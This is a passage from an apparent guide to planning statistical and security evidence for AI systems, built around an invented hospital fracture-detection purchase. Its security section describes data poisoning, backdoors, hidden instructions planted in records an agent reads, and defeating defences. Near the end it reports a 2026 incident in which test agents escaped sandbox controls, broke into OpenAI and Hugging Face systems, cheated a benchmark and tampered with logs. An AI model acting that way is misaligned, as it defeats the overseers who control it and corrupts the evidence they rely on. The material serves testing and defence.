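Published benchmarks have the same weakness. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test called DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The standard error, which measures how much a score would vary with a different draw of questions, was 0.44 points under the ordinary formula and 1.34 after Miller allowed for shared passages. The 9,622 questions were therefore worth about 1,000 independent ones. On another benchmark, the ordinary formula's error was only 10% too small, so the size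 of the correction has to be estimated from each benchmark's data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a paper by Messing that found standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. Reaching the precision that such a pipeline reports would take roughly three to six times as many questions.

### Models that answer differently each time

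Fracture software usually gives the same score each time it reads the same image, but a language model's output often varies for the same input because the model draws each word partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, warns that scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Miller splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts, one from which questions the test happens to include and one from how the model happens to answer them:

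Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

Here x is the model's average score on a question, σ² is the variance of its answers to that question, n is the number of questions and K is the number of times the model answers each one. Raising K shrinks only the second part. In Miller's example, with questions spread evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question twice cuts the variance by a third, answering it four times cuts it by half, and further repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds.

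Repetition is therefore useful when questions are scarce. When Miller compares two hypothetical models on 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. The tester must still average the ten answers to each question, because counting them as 1,980 separate questions would bring back the clustering error. Making the model less random for the test changes the model being tested and can increase the variance between questions.

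The average is the wrong summary for a claim that a model can't do something. A model that gives a dangerous answer in 1% of attempts looks safe on average, but someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one such answer.

### Wrong answer keys and AI graders

Testers can count mistakes only if they know the right answers. An answer key that leaves out fractures makes the software look better than it is, as the earlier calculation showed. A key that marks normal X-rays as fractures can make it look much worse, even if such errors are rare. Suppose the department's key wrongly marks 1% of the year's 18,000 normal X-rays as fractures. The key then contains 180 false fractures alongside the 2,000 real ones. If the software flags 95% of the real fractures and 10% of the false ones, its apparent score is 1,918 out of 2,180, or 88%. Software that detects 95% of real fractures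 would fail C1 because of a 1% error in the key, and a larger sample would only make the wrong result look more certain.

*Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes metamorphic testing, which partly helps when there is no answer key. Testers check whether outputs relate to each other as they should, instead of whether each output is correct. For example, turning an X-ray by two degrees should not change whether the software flags it. The department could run this check on thousands of images that no radiologist has read. It would find inconsistent behaviour, but software that missed the same fracture at every angle would pass.

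Many evaluations of language models now use another AI model to mark the answers. Let s be the share of right answers that the grader accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts by mistake. If the true score is p, the measured score is

m = s × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (m − f) / (s − f).

A grader that accepts 98% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones would turn a true score of 89.7% into a measured 91%, which is enough to move a model across a 90% mark. Correcting for this involves dividing by s − f, here 0.68, which widens the margin of error by nearly half. The test then needs more than twice as many items to keep the same margin, and people have to mark a sample by hand to estimate s and f. The same paper on disposition drift cites work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect AI judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a limit.

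The correction assumes that s and f are the same in the test as in the hand-marked sample. A grader that favors fluent writing will accept more wrong answers from a more fluent model, so testers need to check the grader again for each model they compare.

### Averages that hide weak groups

Waymo's 68% average reduction in crash rate hides large differences between cities. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the cars' crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, so the study does not show that the cars were worse there, but the average is weak evidence that they were safer there. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark.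 That figure covers a different kind of crash and a later period, so it doesn't correct the earlier one.

A plan therefore needs a sample size for every group that has its own claim. The 184 fractures that are enough to test C1 would include only about 37 in children, far too few to test C2. Very small groups may not have enough cases for any feasible test to be conclusive. The department sees about 40 elbow fractures in children a year, and even if the software flagged all 40, the true miss rate could be as high as 7%.

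Planners also have to choose the groups before testing, because anyone who looks at 20 groups afterwards, including a vendor looking for a good result, will probably find one that did well or badly by chance.

### What NIST recommends

NIST, the US standards agency, has begun to publish guidance on these questions. In January 2026 it introduced a draft, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and AI agents, including how to define an objective, choose a benchmark, run the test, and analyse and report the results.

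The statistical detail is in a second document, AI 800-3, from February 2026. In its summary, *New Report*, NIST asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error because it allows for chance in the choice of test questions, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

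For the X-ray department, benchmark accuracy would be the software's score on these 5,000 past X-rays. The purchase depends on generalized accuracy, which is the software's score on similar future patients. Neither covers patients unlike these, such as those X-rayed on a machine the department buys next year.

NIST recommends that evaluators choose a formula that matches the quantity they want to estimate, state their assumptions, and consider running each question several times. It also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates both the ability of each system and the difficulty of each question. In a trial on 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower margins of error than simple averaging. It can also help evaluators find the sources of error. For example, the models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, but their answers to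 the same question varied much more between runs on one task than on the other. The method requires more assumptions than simple averaging, though it gives evaluators some ways to check them.

NIST says no single formula suits every evaluation. Its guidance is about language models, but the distinction between the two accuracies applies equally to X-rays. A department with no statistician could use it by asking the vendor which accuracy the margin of error describes.

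### Why the threshold comes first

The 5% error rate holds only if the department follows the rule it chose. Suppose the software flags 170 of 184 fractures, or 92.4%. It fails under the rule above because it missed 14 fractures and the limit was 11. The clinical lead suggests approving it anyway because 92.4% is more than 90%. But software with a true rate of exactly 90% would score 90% or more in about half of all such tests, so switching rules after the result would raise the chance of wrongly approving such software from about 4% to about 50%.

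Thresholds can also move in less obvious ways. Someone might exclude four of the missed fractures because the images were blurred, although nobody had checked the successes for blurred images. So the plan should fix the exclusions, the answer key, the cut-off score and the sample size along with the pass mark. The disposition-drift paper took this approach from earlier work that fixed in advance how small a difference had to be to count as no difference.

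A threshold chosen in advance can still be wrong. The department chose 90% on the assumption that clinicians will find at least half of the unflagged fractures, but they may find only a third in the reading study. The department should then change the threshold, record the reason, and test the software against the new threshold on images it has not yet used, because the results that prompted the change cannot also serve as an independent test of it. Checking the results every week and stopping at the first pass causes a similar problem and needs its own correction.

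### Five claims at once

Suppose that evidence eventually supported all five claims, each at 95% confidence. The confidence that all five conclusions are right together would be lower. Each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, and in the worst case the errors never coincide, so the chances add up:

1 − (5 × 0.05) = 75%.

The joint confidence is therefore at least 75%. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%. It could be higher here because C1 and C2 share images and radiologists, so some of their errors would occur together. To guarantee 95% joint confidence, the department could test each claim at 99% confidence, which would raise the sample for C1 from 184 fractures to 311.

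Whether a correction for testing several claims is worth paying for depends on how the department uses the results. If it will buy only when every claim passes, the chance of buying software that fails a particular claim is at most 5% even without the correction, because that claim's own test would have to pass it by mistake. The correction matters more when a single success is enough, as when a vendor tests five products and advertises the one that passed.

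Requiring every claim to pass also creates a risk of rejecting good software. If all four claims that the department can test before purchase were true and each test had 80% power, all four would pass only about 41% of the time, assuming independent results. The 500 fractures planned for C1 and the 400 for C2 give those tests well above 80% power if the software's true rate is 95%, so the department would do better to spend any extra money on C3 and C4.

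## Studies of people using the system

Only a study of clinicians using the software can support C3, the claim that they will miss 5% of fractures with it instead of 8%. Studies with users are also needed to show that clinicians notice when the software is wrong, know which images it handles badly, and can take over when it fails. A vendor's laboratory test can show that a warning appears on the screen, but not that a tired clinician reads it.

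Testing an AI against people does not show how well people perform when they use it. Suppose, in an invented example, that an AI working alone correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases and physicians working alone correctly diagnosed 36%. Physicians using the AI would beat 83% only if they corrected its mistakes more often than they replaced its correct answers with wrong ones, and the two separate scores do not show whether they would.

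### A checklist from the Pentagon

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 lists eight things for testers to evaluate under human-machine integration. The right-hand column below turns them into questions for the invented X-ray department.

| Item in the manual | Question for the X-ray department |
|---|---|
| Tasks of the people and the system, and what could get in the way | Does the clinician look at the image before or after seeing the flag? |
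| Usability | Can a clinician see which bone the flag marks without opening another window? |
| Accuracy, unintended actions, response time and workload | How often are flags right, and do they arrive in time on a busy evening? |
| Whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions | Given an image, can clinicians guess whether the software will flag it? |
| Confidence between user and system | Do clinicians trust flags more on the images where flags are more often right? |
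| Recognising and reacting to unexpected behaviour | If flags stop for an hour, how soon does anyone notice? |
| Instructions and resources | Can a temporary doctor learn the software's limits on a first shift? |
| Effectiveness and suitability of people and machine as a team | How many fractures do clinicians miss when they use the software? |

Copying the list unchanged would cause some problems. "Workload" in the third item means how much work the system can handle, not how hard its users have to work. The manual calls elsewhere for cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, so a plan should add the users' workload as a separate item. The fifth item covers only whether confidence exists. Clinicians who believed every flag would satisfy it, so the department needs to find out whether the confidence is deserved. None of the eight items includes a comparison with people working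 without the system, which is half of C3.

### Reliance, workload and time

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance means rejecting the output when it is right. To measure either one, the department has to know what the same clinicians would have done alone. Suppose C1 and C3 both hold exactly and clinicians accept every correct flag. The year's 2,000 fractures might then divide like this:

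| | Found with the AI | Missed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found without the AI | 1,800 | 40 |
| Missed without the AI | 100 | 60 |

The software leaves 200 fractures unflagged, and clinicians miss 100 of them. They would have missed 60 of those without the software. Over-reliance accounts for the other 40, which they would have found alone but overlooked because no flag appeared. The table includes no under-reliance, meaning that clinicians never overrule a correct flag. If they overruled 2% of the 1,800 correct flags, they would miss another 36 fractures, raising the total to 136, or 6.8% of all 2,000 fractures, which would not support C3.

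Clinicians can also over-rely on the software by accepting a false flag and putting a healthy wrist in plaster. The department should therefore count how many healthy limbs clinicians call broken, with and without the software's flags. The rate at which clinicians agree with the software is a poor measure, because a clinician who never corrects its mistakes would score highest.

A clinician who reads 61 fractures will see only about six that the software failed to flag, which is too few to test whether clinicians notice its errors. The department can run a separate session in which it removes flags from some obvious fractures and adds flags to some healthy bones. It should keep those results apart from the test of C3, because clinicians who see many errors in one afternoon may stop trusting the software altogether.

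Studies usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate their effort, frustration and performance, among other things. A rise in workload matters even if accuracy improves, because staff may abandon software that exhausts them. Time should come from the image viewer's log and cover the period from when the clinician opens an image to the final decision, including time spent checking false flags. Asking clinicians whether they feel faster is not a substitute, as the trials with software developers show.

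### Walkthroughs

The cheapest study doesn't need a working AI, so it can happen while the vendor is still designing the screen. The clinical lead could print 20 X-rays, draw flags on some of them, and ask five clinicians, one at a time, to say aloud what they would do with each patient. The lead might also ask what they conclude from an image without a flag. If two of the five answer that the software has checked it and found nothing, they could make the mistake described earlier and assume this about an image the software has not started reading.

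A walkthrough suits the manual's items on tasks, usability and instructions. If two of five clinicians are confused, that is reason enough to change the screen, but five people are too few to show how common the confusion is. A walkthrough also can't show whether clinicians find more fractures with the system.

### Reader studies and the sample size for C3

Once the department has a working version and images with known answers, it can run a reader study. Simulators serve the same purpose for pilots and drivers. Each clinician reads the same images twice, with and without flags, so that the two readings of each fracture can be compared. The sessions should be several weeks apart to let memories fade, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians should see the flags first. Apart from the flags, the viewer should look the same both times, because a better screen could otherwise account for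 the improvement.

Only the fractures whose outcome changes provide evidence of an effect. Let b be the share that the AI rescues, meaning that a clinician misses them alone and finds them with the flags, and let c be the share that clinicians find alone and lose with the flags. If b is 5% and c is 2%, the miss rate falls from 8% to 5%, as C3 requires. The number of fractures needed is

n = [z₁ × √(b + c) + z₂ × √(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

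Here z₂ is 0.842, for 80% power as before, and z₁ is 1.96, which allows a 5% error split between the two directions because flags could also make clinicians worse. That gives

n = [1.96 × √0.07 + 0.842 × √0.0691]² / 0.03² ≈ 608.3,

or about 610 fractures. In a study of that size, clinicians would do equally well or badly both times on about 567 fractures, and the result would depend on the other 43, some 31 rescued and 12 lost.

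The study size needed to detect the same net improvement depends on how many fractures the AI causes clinicians to miss. If it helped them catch an extra 3% of fractures and caused no new misses, 260 fractures would be enough. If it helped them catch all 8% that they miss alone but caused them to miss 5% that they would have caught, the department would need about 1,130. Planners who assume that software can only help will therefore make the study too small. Without pairing, the study would need about 2,120 fractures, half read with flags and half without.

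Ten clinicians reading 200 images each, as proposed in the matrix, could cover 610 fractures if each read a different set of 61 fractures and 139 normal images. But the tests on past X-rays will supply only about 500 fractures in the department's usual mix of ages. To find 110 more, the radiologists would have to read another 1,100 X-rays, which would cost about $7,000 at the matrix's rate, nearly as much as the reader study. With 500 fractures, the study's power would be about 72%.

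Even with 610 fractures, the study can estimate the improvement only roughly. If the measured improvement were exactly 3 points, the true improvement would probably lie between 0.9 and 5.1 points, or roughly 20 to 100 more fractures found a year. The study could show that the flags help without showing that they lead clinicians to find the promised 60. It also takes place in a quiet room, and nearly a third of its images show fractures, compared with a tenth on a normal shift. Clinicians who expect fractures may look harder and miss fewer, which would leave fewer for the software to catch.

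### Why few readers weaken the result

The figure of 610 treats the clinicians as interchangeable. In practice, one may use flags as a second opinion while another stops examining unflagged images. Ten clinicians are only a small sample of the people who will work in the department over the years, and more images cannot make up for that. The uncertainty in the average improvement has two parts:

Var(improvement) = τ² / R + σ² / N

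R is the number of clinicians, N is the total number of fractures they read, and σ² is 0.0691, the quantity under the second square root above. τ measures how much the software's true benefit varies between clinicians. If the benefit averages 3 points and τ is also 3 points, about one clinician in six does worse with the flags.

With ten clinicians and 610 fractures, the power is then about 56% instead of 80%. Reaching 80% with ten clinicians would take about 2,800 fractures. With seven, no number of fractures would be enough, because the first part of the formula alone is too large. Thirty clinicians reading about 20 fractures each would give about 71% power with the same total reading as the original ten clinicians. These figures are optimistic, because the department would have to estimate τ from the same few people.

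Giving all ten clinicians the same 61 fractures would not help either, because their 610 readings would not be independent. Ten clinicians are enough only if nobody else will ever use the software, and few hospitals have such stable staff. In that case, the differences between the clinicians are part of the result rather than a source of uncertainty.

### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns the AI by chance to some people or tasks during real work. It becomes possible when the system is nearly finished, and it can show that the AI caused a difference outside the reading room. For C3, the X-ray department would probably have to switch flags on and off by whole shifts, because clinicians can see each other's screens. The trial would need at least 2,120 fractures, more than the department sees in a year. Switching by shift raises that number, because fractures within a shift share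 the same staff. It would take several hospitals and could not finish before the purchase decision in week 28.

The largest trial of AI help with hands-on biology was carefully run but did not produce a clear answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, without their usual safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Couriers collected and shuffled the samples so the assessors did not know which group had produced each one.

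Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The difference was not significant, but that is weak evidence that the AI made no difference. The success rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62 times the rate without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and with so few successes the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. Results on partial progress favoured the AI group, which had a higher success rate at growing cells (69% against 55%, P = 0.059) and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

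The trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not transform what novices could do in eight weeks. It does not support an inability claim about the much stronger models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The results also distinguish what the models knew from how people used them. The models did well on biology benchmarks, but participants who used them more did not do better at growing cells. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration.

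The clearest evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a study of 16 developers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The developers had logged these times themselves, so their overall impression contradicted their own records.

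By contrast, an earlier trial of 96 Google engineers, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), found that AI features cut the time spent on a complex task by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Both results could be right, since developers who know a large project well have less to gain from AI than people doing a task researchers chose for them, but neither shows how much the tools of 2026 help.

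METR tried to update its result, but many developers now refuse to take part because they do not want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The raw estimates from METR (2026), based on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, suggest that AI cut task time by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no change. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one said that these included jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the true benefit is probably larger than the estimates but considers the data very weak evidence of its size.

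Surveys avoid the refusals but bring back the problem of self-assessment. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and, depending on the question, producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. In the two extreme cases where METR could inspect the public output, it was confident that the respondents had overstated their gains.

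METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), dropped the group without AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold gain. The pilot measures the advantage of one model over another on a single task, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI.

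The X-ray department can avoid this problem by measuring early how well clinicians read X-rays without the system's flags. Its reader study finishes in week 10, before the pilot can start. If it waited a year, clinicians used to the flags might refuse to read without them, or read worse than before.

### Field pilots

A pilot is usually the last study that can be run, because it needs the finished system, real patients and a safeguard such as the radiologists' later checks. It can reveal problems that other designs miss, including flags that arrive after the patient has left and clinicians who wait for a flag before looking at the image.

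The weakness of the department's pilot is that it compares two seasons. Switching flags on for half of the shifts would remove that problem, but each half would contain only about 230 fractures, so a true improvement from 8% to 5% would be statistically significant only about one time in four. The pilot can therefore uncover a serious problem or support the reader study's result on a normal shift, but it can't establish C3 by itself.

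Reliance also changes over time. In the biology trial, people using AI became less convinced of its usefulness between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The department should measure over-reliance at both the start and end of its 12 weeks. To test whether clinicians can take over, it can switch the software off for a day without warning, provided the radiologists check that day's images promptly. Because a day brings only five or six fractures, this would show whether staff notice the outage and know what to do, but not whether their skill has declined. To measure that, clinicians would have to repeat the reading without flags after months of use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists loss of skill among the harms that may appear only after long use or when the tool is taken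 away.

### What the results allow people to say

The same guidelines, from May 2026, contain 33 recommendations based on five kinds of validity, and give example wording for each kind. Applied to a reader study that measured an improvement of 3 points, they would lead to statements like these:

| Question | Wording the evidence allows | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Did the study measure the right thing? | "Clinicians missed fewer fractures, as two radiologists judged them" | "Clinicians became better at diagnosis" |
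| Did the AI cause the difference? | "Showing clinicians the flags changed the miss rate" | "AI improves fracture care" |
| Where does the result apply? | "The result probably holds for similar clinicians, images and software" | "The software works in hospitals" |
| How large and certain is the effect? | "The miss rate fell by 3 points, with a range of 0.9 to 5.1" | "The effect was significant", with no size |
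| Can others check it? | "An outside statistician reran the analysis and got the same figures" | "The result is proven" |

A non-significant result does not show that AI had no effect. A summary of the biology trial should therefore say that it found no clear difference, and give its range.

The guidelines also replace "significant" and "non-significant" with "suggestive", "strong" and "very strong", and for new claims about AI's effects they lower the usual cut-off from P < 0.05 to P < 0.005. In the biology trial, the advantage in growing cells had a P value of 0.025 even among people who attended nearly all the sessions, so it would be suggestive at most. Under the stricter cut-off, the X-ray reader study would need about 1,030 fractures instead of 610. That seems excessive for one department's purchase but reasonable for a vendor that wants to advertise the result everywhere. The guidelines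 are new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies.

An evidence plan can usefully include a sentence with blanks for the people, task, AI, effect, comparison and period. In a study of an AI that flags fractures on X-rays, the clinical lead can fill in everything except the effect before the study starts: "Among this department's clinicians reading past limb X-rays, showing the AI's flags changed the share of fractures missed by an estimated __, compared with reading the same images without flags, in two sessions several weeks apart. Claims about live shifts need further evidence."

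## Security testing

The X-ray department's reader study and its tests of C1 and C2 all use unaltered images. A claim that a system works in certain conditions is incomplete if an attacker can choose the conditions, because the attacker will look for a case in which the system fails. Software that flags 95% of fractures in ordinary images might miss every fracture in images that an intruder has altered, and the test of C1 would not reveal this.

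Each capability claim therefore needs a matching security claim about who might want the system to fail and how they could make it fail. Kapusta and colleagues treat attackers as an outside cause of risk, to assess alongside the others. This puts security in the same plan as performance and safety, and makes failures like that of the robot with the doctored sensor signal easier to spot.

### Writing the threat model

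A threat model describes the attackers a system should withstand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, control and knowledge. For predictive AI, such as the fracture software, the goal may be to make the system unusable, to make it give wrong answers or to extract private information. The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where the attacker knows everything about the model, to "black-box", where the attacker can only submit inputs and see the results.

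The taxonomy has no heading for skill, time or money. A plan should add them, because they determine whether an attack is worth anyone's while, and it should also name the claim that fails if the attack succeeds. The invented department might write:

| Attacker | Access | Skill and budget | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder who alters images to extort money from the hospital | A stolen staff login that can change stored images; sees flags but not the model | Good with networks, knows little about AI, has a few weeks | C4 |
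| Employee with a grudge | Their own login | Ordinary computer skills, a few evenings | C4 |
| Criminals who break into the vendor | Training data or update files | Highly skilled, has months | C1, C2 and C5 |

The department should also write down which attackers it is not trying to stop, such as a foreign intelligence service. Otherwise readers may assume the tests covered them.

People who write threat models for AI can easily overlook simple attacks. An intruder who can alter an X-ray can also delete it, which takes no knowledge of AI. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector was unsure about, researchers found 100 that attackers had disguised. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematical methods common in the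 research literature. Testers should try simple methods like these first.

### Kinds of attack and the claims they threaten

| Kind of attack | What the attacker does | X-ray claims at risk | When testing is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Plants or changes examples that the model learns from | C1, C2, C4 | During training for the vendor; afterwards, the buyer can examine only the model's behaviour |
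| Misleading inputs | Changes an input so that the model gets it wrong | C4 | Once there is a working model, and again in the full system |
| Extraction | Queries the model to copy it or recover its training data | None of the five | Once the model answers queries |
| Hidden instructions | Puts text addressed to the AI in something it will read | None, unless the vendor adds an agent | Once the agent is connected to its sources |
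| Compromised supplier | Tampers with a model, software component or update before delivery | All five, especially C5 | At delivery and at every update |

Good test results are weak evidence that a model's training data was not poisoned. If the poisoning makes the model worse on all images, the test of C1 will probably detect it. But an attacker can also plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail only when an image contains a particular pattern, and a model with a backdoor could pass the tests of C1, C2 and C3. The department therefore has to rely partly on the vendor's records of where its training data came from.

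Extraction would not undermine any of the five claims, which suggests that a claim is missing. If the vendor trains on the department's images, someone might recover patient information from the model. The department should add a privacy claim or record that the hospital's data-protection officer is handling this.

The fracture software only scores images, so a sentence in a referral letter cannot mislead it. The booking agent that the vendor might offer later would read old records, which could contain instructions from an outsider. Vassilev and colleagues explain that generative models receive data and instructions through the same channel, and that current defences do not fully protect them. They suggest designing systems on the assumption that such attacks can succeed. Because it is very hard to show that the agent ignores hidden instructions, a plan can instead use the claim that an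 agent that obeys one can only propose an appointment. That claim depends on limits in the booking system, which testers can check with ordinary tests.

Supplier attacks are difficult to detect because nobody can read a model's parameters for signs of tampering as they could read source code. Planted behaviour can also survive later safety training. Attackers can build a model that behaves well at full size but badly once compressed to run on cheaper hardware, so a test of the full-size model may miss the problem. The department should test the exact file it will install and record its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

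The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 requires survivability tests of AI-enabled weapons and other military systems to include data poisoning, evasion, extraction and interrogation (querying a system to obtain information). The manual excludes generative AI, so it gives little guidance on hidden instructions.

### Why a clean attack test is weaker evidence

Suppose that one in a million of the possible small alterations to a particular X-ray removes the flag without a warning. The network manager tries 3,000 alterations at random and finds none that works. By the rule of three, the manager can correctly conclude that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 would work, but the test had only a 0.3% chance of finding one.

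An attacker would use each response from the model to choose the next attempt, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Limiting the number of queries is only a partial defence, because attackers can practise on a similar model of their own. Even an accurate failure rate of one in a million would therefore give almost no indication of whether an attacker would succeed.

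Past research also gives reason for caution, because researchers often tested their defences only against weak attacks. One study bypassed ten methods for detecting misleading inputs, and another defeated 13 published defences with attacks designed for each one.

As with any inability claim, testers who report the result of an attack test should include their skill, time and access, what they knew about the system, which defences were on and how far they got. The decision-maker can then compare the testers with the attackers in the threat model. The same information matters when an attack succeeds. The department should not go ahead if the attack took an afternoon with a staff login, but it might accept the risk if the attack took months and the vendor's cooperation.

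Vassilev and colleagues defend adversarial testing on similar grounds. It can close off enough routes to make a successful attack cost more than many attackers will spend, though it cannot prove that no attack exists. The argument is weakest for attackers with a lot of money.

AI is also changing how much a tester or an attacker can do in a day. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, reports that new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. "Ten days of testing" therefore means little unless the report names the AI tools the testers used, and the release of a much better tool is a reason to test again.

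### Planning the tests

*Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), the Department of War's Manual 5000.103, sets the current US rules on planning security tests. It took effect in February 2026 and covers all of the Department's systems, including prototypes that are not yet part of a formal programme. The manager must set up a cyber working group before signing any contract or issuing the first request for proposals.

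The Department of War's summary lists six activities that the group repeats as the system changes. The group reviews the security requirements, studies current threats, maps the attack surface (all the routes by which someone could reach the system), helps identify critical functions, draws on earlier test results and assesses how cyberattacks could affect the mission. If a requirement can't be measured or tested, the group recommends a change. It then links each requirement to a test and a decision in the integrated decision support key, much as the X-ray department does in its matrix. The test plans must cover the most likely and the most dangerous actions an adversary might take.

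The manual is much less specific about AI. Its list of things to examine includes three AI items: poisoned data, "altered analytics and other attacks", and model extraction. Hidden instructions would have to count as "other attacks". NIST's taxonomy describes the attacks in far more detail, but it is voluntary, and Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave open how much risk to accept and how to decide whether to deploy. An evidence plan can use NIST's terms and the manual's procedure, but the department still has to set its own thresholds.

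The manual requires testers to be qualified and independent of the system's developers. It forbids planners from leaving out a component because they know it is weak, and testers from changing the plan because they expect a failure. Independence also helps when everyone is honest, since developers tend to test for the attacks they had in mind when they built the defence. Vassilev and colleagues want the designers of a defence to try to break it too, but they note that this is difficult and slow, so designers often do it badly. Ideally, the designers test first and give their notes to the outside testers, who would otherwise spend days learning what the designers could explain in an hour.

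Testers should try each defence separately early on, when the complete system may not exist, and whenever they need to know what each one contributes. A strong outer defence can hide a weak inner one, because testers who never get past the first cannot examine the second. The simplest solution is to let testers start from inside the outer defence.

All the defences need to be tested together before the decision to deploy, because their failures may overlap. Suppose a filter stops 90% of attacks and the model behind it resists 90% on its own. If their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through, but if the attacks that beat the filter also beat the model, 10% do. Vassilev and colleagues warn that AI-based detectors may fail on the same cases as the models they monitor. Defences can also reduce accuracy, so the department should test C1 with them switched on.

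When testing everything at once is too dangerous, the manual lets testers split the work into segments, provided the combined data are good enough to evaluate the system as if they came from one event.

### Containing the tests

Security tests can also cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI agents can turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

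METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on six days that three investigators spent at OpenAI, found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, or isolated environments, took part. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every task in the benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. In its first disclosure, OpenAI said that the models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the tasks. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

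The incident made the benchmark useless as evidence, because a score means little if the agents can cheat. The break-in was better evidence of hacking ability than any score, but it is not an acceptable way to collect evidence.

The incident followed earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used Artifactory, a store for software packages, to communicate with one another in May, then compromised it in early July and caused an outage. They later escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software. Nobody can know whether halting the tests in May would have prevented the attack, but a plan should state in advance which events will stop testing and who has the authority to stop it.

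A developer can be wrong that its test environment is secure, as OpenAI was. An evidence plan should therefore have someone try to escape from the environment before any agent goes in. This matters most for claims that a model lacks a capability, because testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the familiar precautions of isolating whatever runs code and monitoring the passwords and machine accounts that could turn a small breach into a large one. Logs and scoring software should also be out of the agents' reach.

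Manual 5000.103 requires testers to use separate test ranges instead of live systems when there is a risk to safety or data, and to agree on lists of what they may and may not attack. Human testers can follow these lists themselves, but network controls have to enforce them for AI agents.

The X-ray department faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If an altered X-ray reached the live archive, a clinician might treat a patient based on it. The tests therefore need a separate copy of the archive with invented patient names.

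### Testing C4

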